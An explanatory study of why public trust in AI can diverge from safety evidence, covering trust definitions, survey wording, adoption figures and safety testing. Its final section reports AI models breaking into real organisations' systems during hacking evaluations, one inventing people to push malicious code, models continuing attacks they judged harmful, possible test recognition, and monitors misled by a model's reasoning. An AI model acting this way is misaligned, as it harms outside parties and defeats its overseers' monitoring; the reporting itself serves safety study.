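# Why public trust in AI can drift apart from evidence of its safety

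## What trust, trustworthiness, reliance and adoption mean

Public trust in artificial intelligence (AI) is the extent to which people expect AI systems to serve them well when something is at stake. Governments, companies and journalists track it through opinion surveys, trust indices and counts of AI users. They often take a rising figure as a sign that the technology is doing well, which is justified only if the figures change with the safety of the systems. The figures may instead change with familiarity, brand names or the approval of institutions that people already respect.

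Psychologists, computer scientists, engineers and philosophers who write about trust in AI use the same few words for different things, and so does everyone else. Someone who says "I trust this tool" may mean that it works, that they would fall back on it when unsure, that it is in some way honest, or only that they use it. *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence* (Everett, Claessens and colleagues, 2026), a review in Nature Reviews Psychology, lists all four meanings.

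### The terms

Trust here means a person's attitude that a system will help them reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and they could be harmed. This definition follows John Lee and Katrina See's 2004 work on automation. *To Trust or Distrust AI* (Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues, 2024) describes it as the most common definition in research on people and AI. Under this definition, a loan officer who uses an AI credit score can trust it only if she sees that a wrong score is possible and would harm her. Asking people whether they trust a program on a trivial task reveals little about trust, because they have little to lose if the program fails.

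Trust also depends on the task. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust* gives the usual form as "A trusts B to do X", and a person can trust a system for one job and distrust it for another. The psychologist Robert Hoffman, for example, was sure that his word processor would handle simple documents and equally sure that it would crash on long ones.

Actual trustworthiness is the extent to which a system has the properties, such as reliability and safety, that would justify trusting it. Perceived trustworthiness is the extent to which a person believes it has them. Researchers often use "trustworthiness" for both, as Mehrotra, Huang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Understanding AI Trustworthiness*, so readers have to work out which one they mean.

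Reliance is acting on a system's output or leaving a task to it, whether or not one claims to trust it. *Twenty-Four Years of Empirical Research on Trust in AI* (2023) gives the example of a physician who delegates a prediction to a medical AI and accepts the result. Because trust is an attitude and reliance is behaviour, a study that records only behaviour does not measure trust.

The adoption rate is the share of a population that uses a system at a stated frequency. Every user counts equally, so a person who opens an app every week and ignores its advice adds as much to the rate as a person who relies on it for decisions about their health.

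Distrust is more than a lack of trust, since someone who has never thought about AI neither trusts nor distrusts it. Scharowski and colleagues showed 1,485 people examples of trustworthy and untrustworthy AI and had them fill in the field's most popular trust questionnaire. The answers fitted two scales, one for trust and one for distrust, better than the single scale the questionnaire's designers had intended. The distrust items are also the negatively worded ones, so phrasing may account for some of the split.

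### One chatbot, four patients

An invented example shows how much trust, trustworthiness, reliance and adoption can differ. A health insurer requires customers to use its medical chatbot before they can book an appointment. The chatbot is very good at spotting harmful drug interactions but poor at recognising urgent symptoms. Four customers open it every week.

Ruth takes a blood thinner and asks a chatbot about ibuprofen. The reply is a clear and correct warning. She thinks the chatbot is a gimmick, ignores the reply and rings her pharmacist.

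Mei describes her baby's rash to a chatbot. The careful wording of the reply persuades her that the chatbot is good at diagnosis, and she would say so to a pollster. She still isn't willing to risk her child's health on its answer, so she takes the baby to a doctor.

Daniel has a tight chest. If pressed, he would not rate the chatbot's accuracy highly, but he likes new technology and feels sure the chatbot will help him. His wife drives him to hospital before he finishes reading its answer.

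Tomás has a swollen leg and lives two hours from the nearest clinic. He expects a chatbot to be wrong about symptoms like his, but he follows its advice to rest because he has nothing else to go on.

| Customer | Actual trustworthiness for this task | Perceived trustworthiness | Trust | Reliance | Weekly user |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | High | Low | Low | Low | Yes |
| Mei | Low | High | Low | Low | Yes |
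| Daniel | Low | Low | High | Low | Yes |
| Tomás | Low | Low | Low | High | Yes |

The weekly adoption rate among these four people is 100 per cent, but only Daniel trusts the chatbot, only Tomás relied on it, and only Ruth had a question it was fit to answer. Reporting the adoption rate would be accurate, but it wouldn't tell readers whether the chatbot was safe for any of the four to use.

Daniel can plausibly trust something he does not think much of. Everett and colleagues separate cognitive trust, which a person reasons out from evidence of ability, from affective trust, which comes from an emotional response. They add that people's ratings of a system's ability do not perfectly match their ratings of trust.

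### From trustworthiness to reliance, and where the chain breaks

These concepts are usually more closely connected than this. In the standard account, which psychologists adapted from a 1995 model of trust inside organisations, a system's real qualities shape a person's impression of it, the impression produces an attitude of trust, and that attitude leads the person to act. If every step worked, surveys and usage figures would be a fair but indirect measure of safety. Everett and colleagues discuss why these steps often fail.

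Few members of the public see an AI system's real qualities, so most people infer them from visible cues. Observers disagree even about a system's accuracy, which seems objective. A sound system can therefore look unsound, and vice versa. According to the review, engineers may be able to program a safe system, but they cannot program people's trust in it. Experiments have given mixed results on whether people trust AI more when they can inspect how it reaches its answers, as developers had hoped.

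A good impression may still not lead to trust if the stakes are too high, as happened with Mei. This gap is hard to see in data because many questionnaires combine "Is it reliable?" and "Do you trust it?" into one score. Everett and colleagues doubt that anyone can or should separate the two completely.

People's trust in AI does not always match their use of it. Some people report that they trust a system but never use it, perhaps because new technology makes them anxious. Others use a system without trusting it. In one cross-cultural preprint, participants reported less trust in AI moral advisers than in human ones, yet shifted their own judgements about as much after advice from either. People may also rely on AI for reasons that have little to do with its safety. In a die-rolling game, players were more likely to cheat when they could hand the decision to an opaque algorithm, perhaps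 because doing so suited them. The review advises policymakers not to treat use of AI as evidence that the public trusts or accepts it.

Trust can be further divided into performance trust, which concerns whether a system is able and reliable, and moral trust, which concerns whether it is ethical and sincere. Moral trust requires only that people judge a machine as if it had morals, whether or not it does. Autonomous weapons with good sensors might be more efficient than soldiers, yet people strongly disapprove of their use in military strikes, largely because they see the weapons as less moral. In another preprint, which covered 20 AI systems, performance ratings predicted overall trust in Google Maps better than morality ratings did, while the reverse was true for autonomous killer drones.

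Moral trust complicates comparisons between public trust and safety records. Suppose customers trust a product less after learning that its maker misled them, while the product's error rate stays the same. They may have lost moral trust for a good reason, but an analyst who looks only at error rates will call the drop irrational.

### Warranted and unwarranted trust

People can also trust a system the right amount for the wrong reason. *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Marasović, Miller and Goldberg, 2020) calls trust warranted when the system's trustworthiness causes it, and unwarranted otherwise.

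Their example is a polished interface. Companies with large budgets tend to build both polished interfaces and accurate models, so a user who trusts a system for its looks will often turn out to be right. But if someone made the model worse and left the interface unchanged, that user's trust would stay the same, because it was never based on the model. They propose measuring trust, changing the real quality of the system (for example, by handicapping it or replacing it with one that is always right), and then measuring trust again. The size of the change indicates how much of the trust was warranted.

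A good system can therefore attract unwarranted trust, which may harm nobody until the system changes. So a single survey that finds high trust in a safe product is weak evidence that the trust is warranted. Distrust is likewise warranted when a system's failings cause it, and warranted distrust is useful because it keeps people from giving the system jobs it does badly.

Applying the test to a whole public requires care because news takes time to reach people. For example, a woman might read an honest audit of a chatbot in March and trust the chatbot accordingly. If the developer quietly switches to a worse model in April, her trust will not change until somebody publishes another audit, but it would be harsh to call it baseless. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes justified trust, which is rational on the evidence, from well-grounded trust, whose object really is trustworthy.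 Her trust is still justified but no longer well-grounded. A fair version of the test would allow time for news of the change to reach her.

Jacovi and Miller allow for second-hand trust. Expert opinion, a record in real use and formal test results can all support warranted trust, provided that only a system capable of the task could pass the evaluation. By that reasoning, trust based on a regulator's approval could also be warranted, if the regulator would withdraw approval once the system got worse. Jacovi and Miller treat trust in the developer as trust between people, which their definition of warranted trust does not cover. Their theory therefore leaves out the kind of trust that may shape public opinion most, since many people know the company but almost nothing about the model.

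### Whether anyone can trust a machine

Some philosophers think it is a misuse of the word to speak of trusting AI, because people can rely on a machine but cannot trust it. In *In AI We Trust*, Ryan (2020) argues that trusting someone involves being confident that they will do something, believing they are competent to do it, and being vulnerable if they don't. Ryan accepts that AI can meet these three conditions. But trust also leaves a person open to betrayal, and it supposes that the other party acts from goodwill or a sense of obligation. Ryan argues that AI cannot meet these further conditions because it has no feelings about the people who depend on it and cannot bear responsibility for what it does.

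The point about betrayal comes from the philosopher Annette Baier. Someone whose alarm clock fails is disappointed, but not betrayed as they would be by a friend who broke a promise. Ryan borrows another example, of a sexist employer who treats his female staff well purely because he fears the law. They can rely on him, but he is not trustworthy. Ryan thinks an AI system can, at best, be relied on in the same way, and that trust should be reserved for the people and organisations behind the software. A user of eBay, for example, relies on the website and trusts the company. *Ethics of AI in Medicine* likewise treats talk of trusting an AI tool as a metaphor for trusting those who design or use it. Ryan also has a practical worry that a company that gets the public to call its software trustworthy may find it easier to avoid blame when the software does harm.

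Other philosophers reply that people trust objects all the time. Tallant, in *You can trust the ladder, but you shouldn't*, holds that people do trust ladders, whether or not they should. Nguyen, in *Trust as an Unquestioning Attitude*, describes a kind of trust in which a person no longer asks whether a thing will work. A climber trusts a rope in this sense when she stops thinking about it. People can also rely on an object without trusting it, as a walker does when she tests every step across a muddy field.

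Kelp and Simion (2024) argue in *Trustworthy AI* that AI systems have functions, so there are facts about how they should work, and people can hold them to that standard rather than merely predict what they will do. Critics objected that a video recommender might be extremely good at keeping people watching while spreading conspiracy theories. Kelp and Simion reply that such a recommender is trustworthy only at keeping people watching. Their reply is consistent, but it shows that "trustworthy" means little without a specified task.

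A study of public opinion does not need to settle the dispute. Everett and colleagues observe that whether machines can be proper objects of trust is separate from whether people treat them as such, and people evidently do. In a preprint they cite, participants found it natural to say "I trust the AI" but not "I trust the moon". Ryan's argument still leaves one difficulty, because a person who tells a pollster that they trust AI may be expressing trust in its maker or in the government that permits it, and that trust can change while the software stays the same.

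### What counts as drift

The question for the rest of this study is how closely public trust follows safety evidence, and what influences trust when it doesn't. Safety evidence means tests, incident records, harm rates and independent assessments that are relevant to how often and how badly a system causes harm. We use it as a proxy for trustworthiness because nobody can observe trustworthiness directly.

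Drift is a change in measured trust over time, or a difference in it between systems, countries or groups of people, without a matching change or difference in safety evidence. If the insurer put a famous hospital's logo on its chatbot and three of the four customers came to trust it, but it still missed as many emergencies as before, trust would have drifted upward. If all four came to distrust it because of a scandal at an unrelated company, trust would have drifted downward.

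Neither change by itself means the customers are wrong. Ruth trusted the chatbot too little for the question she asked, so if a logo had made her trust it more, her trust would have moved closer to the right level by luck. Calibration is how well people's trust matches what the system can do, and measuring it takes data on both.

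## What trust surveys, indices and adoption rates measure

Data on public trust usually come from surveys. Survey designers choose what to ask about, how to phrase the question, which answers to offer and whom to survey, and these choices can shift a result by ten points or more.

### How pollsters produce a trust figure

Survey answers depend heavily on which use of AI the question names. In *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence*, Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues (2025) surveyed 48,340 people in 47 countries for the University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG. They randomly assigned each respondent to questions about AI in general, generative AI (which produces text, images and other content on request), AI in healthcare or AI in human resources. Fifty-two per cent were willing to trust AI in healthcare, compared with 42 per cent in human resources. Because the assignment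 was random, the gap almost certainly comes from the questions rather than from differences between the groups. Respondents asked about healthcare were also told that doctors use the system to inform their decisions, so some of the extra trust may be trust in doctors.

The polling company Morning Consult has found wider gaps in surveys of Americans. *The AI Trust Report* (Laughlin, 2026) puts average net trust in ten leading AI brands at +8.5 in April 2026. In a separate survey that May, Morning Consult asked whom people trust to use AI responsibly. AI companies scored −14 and the federal government −28, while "yourself" scored +16. A reporter could therefore cite the same report as evidence that Americans trust the AI industry or that they don't.

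Countries also rank differently from one survey to another. Norway is one of the most trusting rich countries in Gillespie and colleagues' data, with more than half of respondents willing to trust AI. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich democracies, asked about AI in government instead. Its *Trustworthy artificial intelligence in the public sector* (2026) lists Norway among the countries where over 40 per cent of people have low confidence in their government's use of AI.

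Small differences in phrasing may matter as well. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* includes two surveys from spring 2025. Ipsos found that 31 per cent of Americans trusted their government to regulate AI responsibly, while the Pew Research Center found that 44 per cent trusted it to regulate AI effectively. "Responsibly" may be a harder test than "effectively", although other differences between the surveys could also explain the gap.

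Offering a middle answer has a larger effect. Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compared five recent US surveys for the website Our World in Data. In Pew's, 52 per cent were more concerned than excited about AI and 9 per cent more excited than concerned, while 37 per cent took the middle answer. Two of the other surveys asked about harm and good:

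| Survey, 2026 | More harm | More good | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac, March | 55% | 34% | 11% |
| Gallup, May | 39% | 9% | 52% |

Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) reports that 52 per cent of people said AI does equal amounts of harm and good when given that option. Negative answers were 16 points lower than in Quinnipiac's poll, but positive answers were 25 points lower. Apparently, many people who lean towards AI when pressed prefer not to take a side. The comparison is imperfect because Quinnipiac telephoned people and Gallup surveyed them online about six weeks later.

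Roser found more negative than positive views in all five surveys, so the strength of American opinion depends on the wording but its direction does not. Negative answers outnumber positive ones by less than two to one in Quinnipiac's poll and by more than four to one in Gallup's. The questions are also about concern, harm and good rather than trust. Someone may trust a chatbot to translate a menu and still think AI does society more harm than good.

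The reported level of trust also depends on how analysts group the answers. Morning Consult asked Americans in May 2026 how much they trust AI, and 15 per cent answered "a lot", 22 per cent "some", 27 per cent "a little" and 36 per cent "not at all". Laughlin reports that nearly two-thirds of Americans distrust AI, counting "a little" as distrust. It would be equally accurate to report that nearly two-thirds trust AI at least a little. Gillespie and colleagues similarly describe 54 per cent of people as wary of trusting AI, but that figure includes the 19 per cent of people who said they were neither willing nor unwilling to trust it.

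Survey results can hide people without an opinion in the same way. The OECD asked how confident respondents were that government use of AI would achieve six good outcomes, such as lower costs and fair treatment. It labelled the 35 per cent who were confident of none of them "very skeptical". This definition includes anyone who chose the midpoint of the scale all six times. Neutral and "don't know" answers together reached 25 per cent on some questions.

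Pollsters can draw addresses or telephone numbers at random, or they can question volunteers who have signed up to an online panel. Roser excluded polls of volunteers, citing one in which 20 per cent of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust is a myth. When Pew put the same question to a panel it had recruited at random, 3 per cent agreed.

Gillespie and colleagues used online research panels and matched their samples to national statistics on age, gender and region. This matching does not correct for differences in other traits, such as education. Half of their respondents had a university education, and Stanford HAI warns that the Nigerian sample was more urban and more educated than the country's population.

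### What the international surveys ask

Of the definitions of trust in the large international studies, Gillespie and colleagues' is closest to the one used here. They define trust as willingness to be vulnerable to an AI system, for example by relying on its output or giving it personal data. They ask separately whether AI systems are trustworthy. On average, 58 per cent of people thought so, but only 46 per cent were willing to trust AI. At least 12 per cent must therefore have considered AI systems trustworthy but been unwilling to trust them, as Mei was with her insurer's chatbot.

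The trustworthiness score has two parts. Sixty-five per cent of people had faith in AI's technical ability and 52 per cent in its safety and ethics. The second figure is the closest these surveys come to a public rating of safety, though it combines safety with fairness and privacy.

The public relations firm Edelman asks people how much they trust AI on a nine-point scale and counts the top four points as trust. Its *Trust and Artificial Intelligence at a Crossroads* (2025) covers about 5,000 people in five countries. Edelman's latest yearly Trust Barometer (2026) focuses on people's reluctance to trust others with different values.

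Ipsos shows people statements and records how many agree. In its 2025 survey of 30 countries, 59 per cent agreed that products using AI have more benefits than drawbacks, up from 55 per cent a year earlier. Fifty-two per cent agreed that such products make them nervous, and a person can sensibly agree with both statements. Stanford HAI's AI Index collects results from Ipsos, Gillespie and colleagues, Pew and others rather than running its own survey, so its figures depend on the wording and sampling of the original surveys.

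| Source | Fieldwork | What people rate | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gillespie and colleagues | November 2024 to January 2025, 47 countries | Willingness to trust AI | 46% willing |
| Ipsos, in Stanford HAI | March to April 2025, 30 countries | Own government's regulation of AI | 54% trust it |
| OECD | 2025, OECD members | Six outcomes of government AI use | 35% confident of none |
| Edelman | October 2025, 5 countries | AI as a technology | 32% trust it in the US, 87% in China |
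| Laughlin | Up to April 2026, 28 countries | ChatGPT as a brand | Net trust from +3.0 to +80.4 |

Two reputable surveys can show opposite trends. Gillespie and colleagues found that the share of Brazilians willing to rely on AI fell from 67 per cent in late 2022 to 53 per cent in late 2024. Edelman recorded a 14-point rise in Brazilian trust between November 2023 and October 2025, to 67 per cent. The periods only partly overlap, and trust may have fallen before it recovered. Still, a Brazilian minister who followed only one survey would conclude that the government was losing or winning over the public, depending on the survey.

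### Use without trust

An adoption rate looks more solid than a trust score, but it depends just as much on definitions. Gillespie and colleagues asked people how often they intentionally use AI tools. The answers support any of these adoption rates:

| Minimum frequency | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| A few times a year | 80% |
| Every few months | 66% |
| Monthly | 51% |
| Weekly | 38% |
| Most days | 21% |

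They report 66 per cent as the share who use AI regularly.

Estimates also differ on who uses AI most. Gillespie and colleagues found that 72 per cent of employees in emerging economies use it regularly at work, compared with 49 per cent in advanced ones. But Stanford HAI also reports population-level data showing higher adoption in richer countries. Online surveys in poorer countries may miss many of the people least likely to use AI, which could partly explain the difference. The Economics Observatory cites a survey in which 55 per cent of American adults use AI tools, and Microsoft figures of around 35 per cent for the UK and under 30 per cent for Denmark.

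Even an accurate adoption rate cannot be used to measure trust. Laughlin reports that the share of Americans who use AI chatbots rose from 31 per cent in May 2024 to 49 per cent in April 2026. The share who do not trust AI at all also rose, from 27 per cent in August 2025 to 36 per cent in May 2026. With about 1,000 people in each survey, sampling error alone would rarely produce a nine-point rise.

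In May 2026, 63 per cent of Americans trusted AI only a little or not at all, and 49 per cent use chatbots. These figures add up to 112 per cent, so at least 12 per cent of adults must use chatbots and have little or no trust in AI, if both surveys describe the population accurately. The overlap would be about 31 per cent if use and trust were unrelated, but it is probably between 12 and 31 per cent because people who trust AI tend to use it more. The surveys do not show whether anyone with no trust in AI at all uses chatbots, since the 36 per cent in that group and the 49 per cent who use chatbots could be entirely different people.

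People have several reasons to use AI they don't trust. *Public trust in generative artificial intelligence in China* (Lai, Ran and colleagues, 2026) mentions convenience, an employer's orders, the difficulty of switching and the lack of an alternative. It adds that people's willingness to rely on a chatbot may vary with what is at stake.

People often use AI when little is at stake. Someone who asks a chatbot for a birthday poem can throw the result away, so they hardly need to trust it. Americans report less trust in AI when more is at stake. According to the Economics Observatory, a December 2025 YouGov poll found that 15 per cent trusted AI in financial services and 48 per cent had little or no trust in it. Leisure and entertainment was the only field in which as many people trusted AI as distrusted it.

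Other people feel they have no choice. Among people who distrust AI, 67 per cent in the US and 71 per cent in the UK agreed with Edelman's statement that generative AI "is being forced upon me whether I want it or not". Half of the employees in Gillespie and colleagues' study thought they would be left behind if they did not use AI at work. An employer that requires staff to use a chatbot raises the adoption rate, as the insurer did.

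### One chatbot, 28 levels of trust

ChatGPT offers a useful test because Morning Consult asks about it by name in 28 countries. Laughlin reports these net trust scores, among others:

| Country | Net trust in ChatGPT |
|---|---|
| Nigeria | +80.4 |
| India | +72.5 |
| Brazil | +55.5 |
| South Korea | +47.1 |
| Germany | +21.8 |
| US | +18.0 |
| UK | +11.2 |
| Australia | +6.7 |
| Canada | +3.0 |

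The survey question is whether people trust the brand "to do the right thing", which is closer to moral trust than to a judgement about accuracy. Respondents can also answer "don't know", and a net score doesn't show how many did. Nigeria's score means that at least 80 per cent of respondents there trust ChatGPT. Canada's could mean that people are split almost evenly between trust and distrust, or that most have no opinion.

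High trust in ChatGPT does not imply enthusiasm for AI in general. Pew Research Center's *How People Around the World View AI* covers 25 countries, and the Economics Observatory notes that people were more concerned than excited in all of them except Israel and South Korea. Concern therefore outweighed excitement in Nigeria and India, which are at the top of the ChatGPT ranking.

One possible explanation for the spread is response style, a habit of answering in a certain way whatever the question, such as agreeing with most statements. Edelman's Chinese results suggest that it contributes. Among Chinese respondents who trust AI, 85 per cent also agreed that generative AI is being forced on them, compared with 44 to 49 per cent of those who trust AI in the other four countries. People who like a technology do not usually say it is being forced on them, though these respondents may really feel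 that way.

A habit of saying yes cannot fully explain high reported trust, because it should also raise reported worry. But Gillespie and colleagues found that only 43 per cent of people in China felt worried about AI, while over 80 per cent felt optimistic. Response style also probably changes too slowly to explain why net trust in ChatGPT rose by 11 points in Indonesia and fell by 6.5 points in Australia in the year to April 2026.

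Survey scores may also reflect trust in institutions. In a statistical model by Gillespie and colleagues, the strongest predictor of trust in AI was the belief that current laws and safeguards are adequate and that the organisations developing and using AI will act in the public interest. The scores for ChatGPT fit this fairly well. Twenty-two of the 28 countries also appear in Ipsos's 2025 results on trust in government to regulate AI, and the correlation between the two sets of scores is about 0.7, where 1 would be a perfect match.

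Trust in AI does not always rise with trust in government to regulate it. In both South Korea and Australia, 46 per cent of people trust their government to regulate AI, but net trust in ChatGPT is 40 points higher in South Korea. The OECD found that individuals who trust their government tend to be more hopeful about its use of AI, but countries with high trust in institutions are not consistently more hopeful than countries with low trust. Confidence in AI regulation may matter more than confidence in government generally, or some people may give favourable answers to every question about AI.

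Good evidence also links perceived benefit to trust. In Gillespie and colleagues' study, 82 per cent of people in emerging economies had experienced or observed benefits from AI, against 65 per cent in advanced ones, and people who reported benefits trusted AI more. In each of the four countries with enough data, Edelman found that trust was 36 to 45 points higher among people who said generative AI had helped them understand complex ideas than among those who said it had made no difference. Neither study can establish whether the perceived benefit or the trust came first, since people who already trust a tool may be quicker to give it credit.

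AI may also be more useful where other help is scarce. Gillespie and colleagues suggest that it can widen access to healthcare in places with few medical professionals. Drawing on a study of 14,000 workers in 31 countries, the Economics Observatory reports that people in poorer countries may see AI as a way to modernise, while those in richer countries fear for their jobs. Both would be sensible reasons to welcome ChatGPT, but neither makes it less likely to give a dangerous answer. A man two hours from the nearest clinic, like Tomás, gains more from good advice than one living beside a hospital, but bad advice can also hurt him more.

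Some of the spread in trust scores would be warranted if ChatGPT were safer in some languages than in others. To test this, researchers could give it the same risky requests in each language, have fluent speakers grade the replies, and compare the failure rates with the trust scores. Morning Consult's data contain only the trust scores. But language probably does not explain the widest gap, which is between Nigeria and Canada. English is Nigeria's official language and the main language of most Canadians, so many people in both countries can use ChatGPT in English.

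### The question pollsters leave out

None of these surveys measures how often people think an AI system fails or causes harm, though some include related questions. Gallup asks whether AI does particular jobs better or worse than people do. Americans still think it is worse at driving and at giving medical advice, though fewer think so than in 2023. But someone who says AI is worse than a doctor could mean that it makes one extra mistake in ten thousand consultations or one in ten. Gillespie and colleagues ask whether people have experienced or observed harm from AI, and two in five say they have, but someone who saw one false news story would give the same answer as someone who gets wrong answers every day.

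Academic questionnaires are longer, but they also don't test whether people know how reliable a system is. Lai and colleagues developed a ten-item scale in China that covers how capable a generative AI system seems, how well it responds to people, and how far its answers can be explained and checked. A person could give a system top marks on all ten items without knowing its error rate.

A pollster could name a chatbot and ask how many of its next 100 answers about drug interactions would contain a mistake serious enough to injure someone. If respondents guessed two and a test of the same chatbot found ten, they would have underestimated the rate of such mistakes by a factor of five.

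## What counts as evidence that an AI system is safe

Showing that the public misjudges how often a chatbot makes dangerous mistakes requires knowing how often it makes them. Every kind of safety evidence has gaps that can make a system look safer or more dangerous than it is.

### Harm per use

A harm rate is the number of times a system causes a particular harm, divided by how much people use it. It is the most useful figure to compare with a trust score, but it is hard to get. Robotaxis come closest to having a reliable harm rate, since companies and regulators count both crashes and miles. Harm rates for chatbots are harder to measure because developers have the conversations but seldom learn what users did next, and a hospital treating an injured user may never hear about the chatbot.

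A count of harms means little without a denominator. Fifty injuries would be alarming for a product with a thousand users, but much less so for one with a hundred million. The choice of denominator matters too. Suppose the insurer's chatbot handles a million conversations a month, 10,000 of them about emergencies, and misses one emergency in ten. It fails in 0.1 per cent of all conversations, but in 10 per cent of those about emergencies. If the insurer adds a recipe feature that doubles the number of conversations, the failure rate per conversation halves, even though the chatbot misses as many emergencies as before.

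### Incident records

Incident records list known cases in which a system did harm or nearly did. Companies, courts, journalists and victims contribute to them. The records show that a failure can happen, and often how, but they include only what somebody noticed and reported. The number of recorded incidents can therefore rise simply because more people are looking.

AI developers measure hacking ability with "capture-the-flag" exercises, in which a model must break into a practice network and retrieve a hidden piece of data. On 21 July 2026 OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and entered another company's systems. Two days later Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, started searching its own test records. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that by the next day Anthropic had found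 three incidents in which Claude broke into real organisations' systems. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected. The company made contact with two of the three organisations before publishing, and neither had noticed the intrusion.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, discovered an incident in its own testing through a security alert about unusual data transfers. Its *Incident Report* lists 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations, in 10 of 122 test runs. In the worst case, a model tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented people to press for the code's approval. A human maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no real-world harm.

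| 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| January | A Claude model breaks into outside systems during a test, without Anthropic noticing |
| April | The earliest of Anthropic's three other incidents takes place |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its incident |
| 24 July | Anthropic finds three incidents |
| 28 July | AISI detects the activity in its own tests |
| 30 July | Anthropic discloses its three incidents |
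| 4 August | AISI discloses its incident |
| August | Anthropic finds the January incident |
| 9 September | Anthropic discloses the January incident and revises its explanation of the others |
| 23 October | Anthropic and AISI publish longer analyses of AISI's incident |

These incidents began in January, but none were published until July, so counting them by publication date would give the false impression of a sudden outbreak. The public learned of the January incident about eight months after it happened. By then, people had been using the finished version of the model involved, Claude Opus 4.6, for much of the year.

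Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the company's monitoring had overlooked evaluations, especially those in outside contractors' environments. Staff generally ran automated reviews on only a sample of transcripts after the tests had finished. A search in July also missed a set of transcripts in which the model had internet access. Anthropic later widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million that a first scan flagged. The wider search found no further incidents of similar severity.

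That result depends on how reliable the automated reviewers are. Anthropic tested new monitors that read a model's written reasoning and found that they would have missed the incident Anthropic considered most worrying. The model had repeatedly described its surroundings as a simulation, and the monitors accepted that description.

These disclosures include the total number of runs, but the resulting rates are far apart. Anthropic's July search found break-ins in six of 141,006 runs, or about 1 in 23,500. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 runs in AISI's tests, or about 1 in 5. AISI had deliberately given its models internet access, whereas Anthropic counted every run in which a model could have obtained access, and many of those models may never have been connected.

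Both figures come from tests in which the testers told the models to hack something and switched off the filters that normally block such requests, so neither measures how often the behaviour occurs in ordinary use. AISI saw no clear sign of similar activity outside testing, and said it could not yet tell how likely the behaviour was in other settings.

### Pre-release tests

Developers run most pre-release tests, and contractors and government institutes run others. Testers know how many trials they ran, so they can calculate how much a result with no failures proves.

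If a system has no failures in n independent trials, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95 per cent confidence. Statisticians call this the rule of three. To derive it, suppose the system fails with probability p in each trial. The chance of no failures in n trials is then (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives the highest failure rate that would still produce a clean result at least one time in 20. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3, and because ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small, p ≈ 3/n.

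A chatbot that handles 300 test emergencies without a mistake could still fail in 1 emergency in 100. Ruling out a failure rate above 1 in 100,000 takes 300,000 tests without a failure. Even then, a chatbot that answers ten million such questions a day could give 100 dangerous answers daily.

The rule also assumes that testers notice every failure. If they notice only one in ten, 300,000 trials with no observed failures rule out only failure rates above 1 in 10,000. And it assumes that trials do not affect each other, but in AISI's tests one model left behind accounts and instructions that models in later runs found and used.

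After the incident, AISI researchers built 100 simulated hacking challenges and recorded how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to somebody outside the exercise. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, also report the main reason that each model's written reasoning gave when it held back:

| Model | Developer | Runs with an attempted attack | Main reason for holding back |
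|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | Anthropic | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | Anthropic | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
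| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 0% | Practical obstacles |

If a model attempted each of the 100 challenges once and scored zero, its true attack rate could still be as high as 3 per cent. GPT-5.5's zero is also less reassuring than Opus 5.5's, since a model that holds back mostly because an attack looks difficult might go ahead when one looks easy.

Anthropic's newer models did much better than Mythos 5, but they were also much more likely to recognise the challenge as a test of their behaviour. Mythos 5 raised that possibility in only 2 per cent of runs. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore cannot tell whether the newer models are better behaved or better at spotting tests. Recognising a test can also make a model look worse. In 89 per cent of runs, GPT-6 Astra's reasoning stated that the results from its software tools were fabricated. It might attack less often if it thought the targets were real.

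A model's answers about an action are a poor substitute for observing its behavior. In replays of the original incident, six of seven models often continued an attack in circumstances where they answered, when researchers asked them directly, that it would harm real people. Such a model could get a perfect score on a safety test made up of questions about right and wrong.

Results also depend heavily on the test's design. In Anthropic's simulated version of its own incident, Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions about 30 per cent of the time, a hundred times its rate in AISI's challenges. The scenarios and definitions of harm differed, so both figures can be right, but a reader who saw only the first would get a very different impression of the model from one who saw only the second.

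Testers can only test for what they think of. Nothing in Anthropic's pre-release audits suggested misbehaviour this severe. The company had never tried a hacking exercise that had no permitted solution and mixed signs that it was real with signs that it was simulated.

### Developers' reports and outside reviews

Developers know more about their models than anyone else, but they also choose what to publish and have products to sell. Even a candid report can be wrong, as Anthropic's first account of its incidents was.

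In July Anthropic wrote that the incidents were closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure (a model not acting as its developers intend). It argued that the models had believed, "arguably reasonably", that their targets were simulated. By September Anthropic had concluded that the models' reasoning was biased towards that belief despite considerable evidence against it. The company admitted that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on what Claude said it believed.

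The July account also presented it as reassuring that the newest of the three models had stopped its attack once it concluded that the target was real. Anthropic's researchers later re-ran that model from points in the same transcript, and it continued the attack in most of the new runs, so its stopping the first time may have been luck.

Independent reviewers can catch weak arguments, though they often work from the developer's material. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk that Claude Opus 4.6 would carry out sabotage. METR (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe was "very low but not negligible" but considered several of the supporting claims weak. It was more confident in this conclusion because the model had already been in public use for weeks without a major incident.

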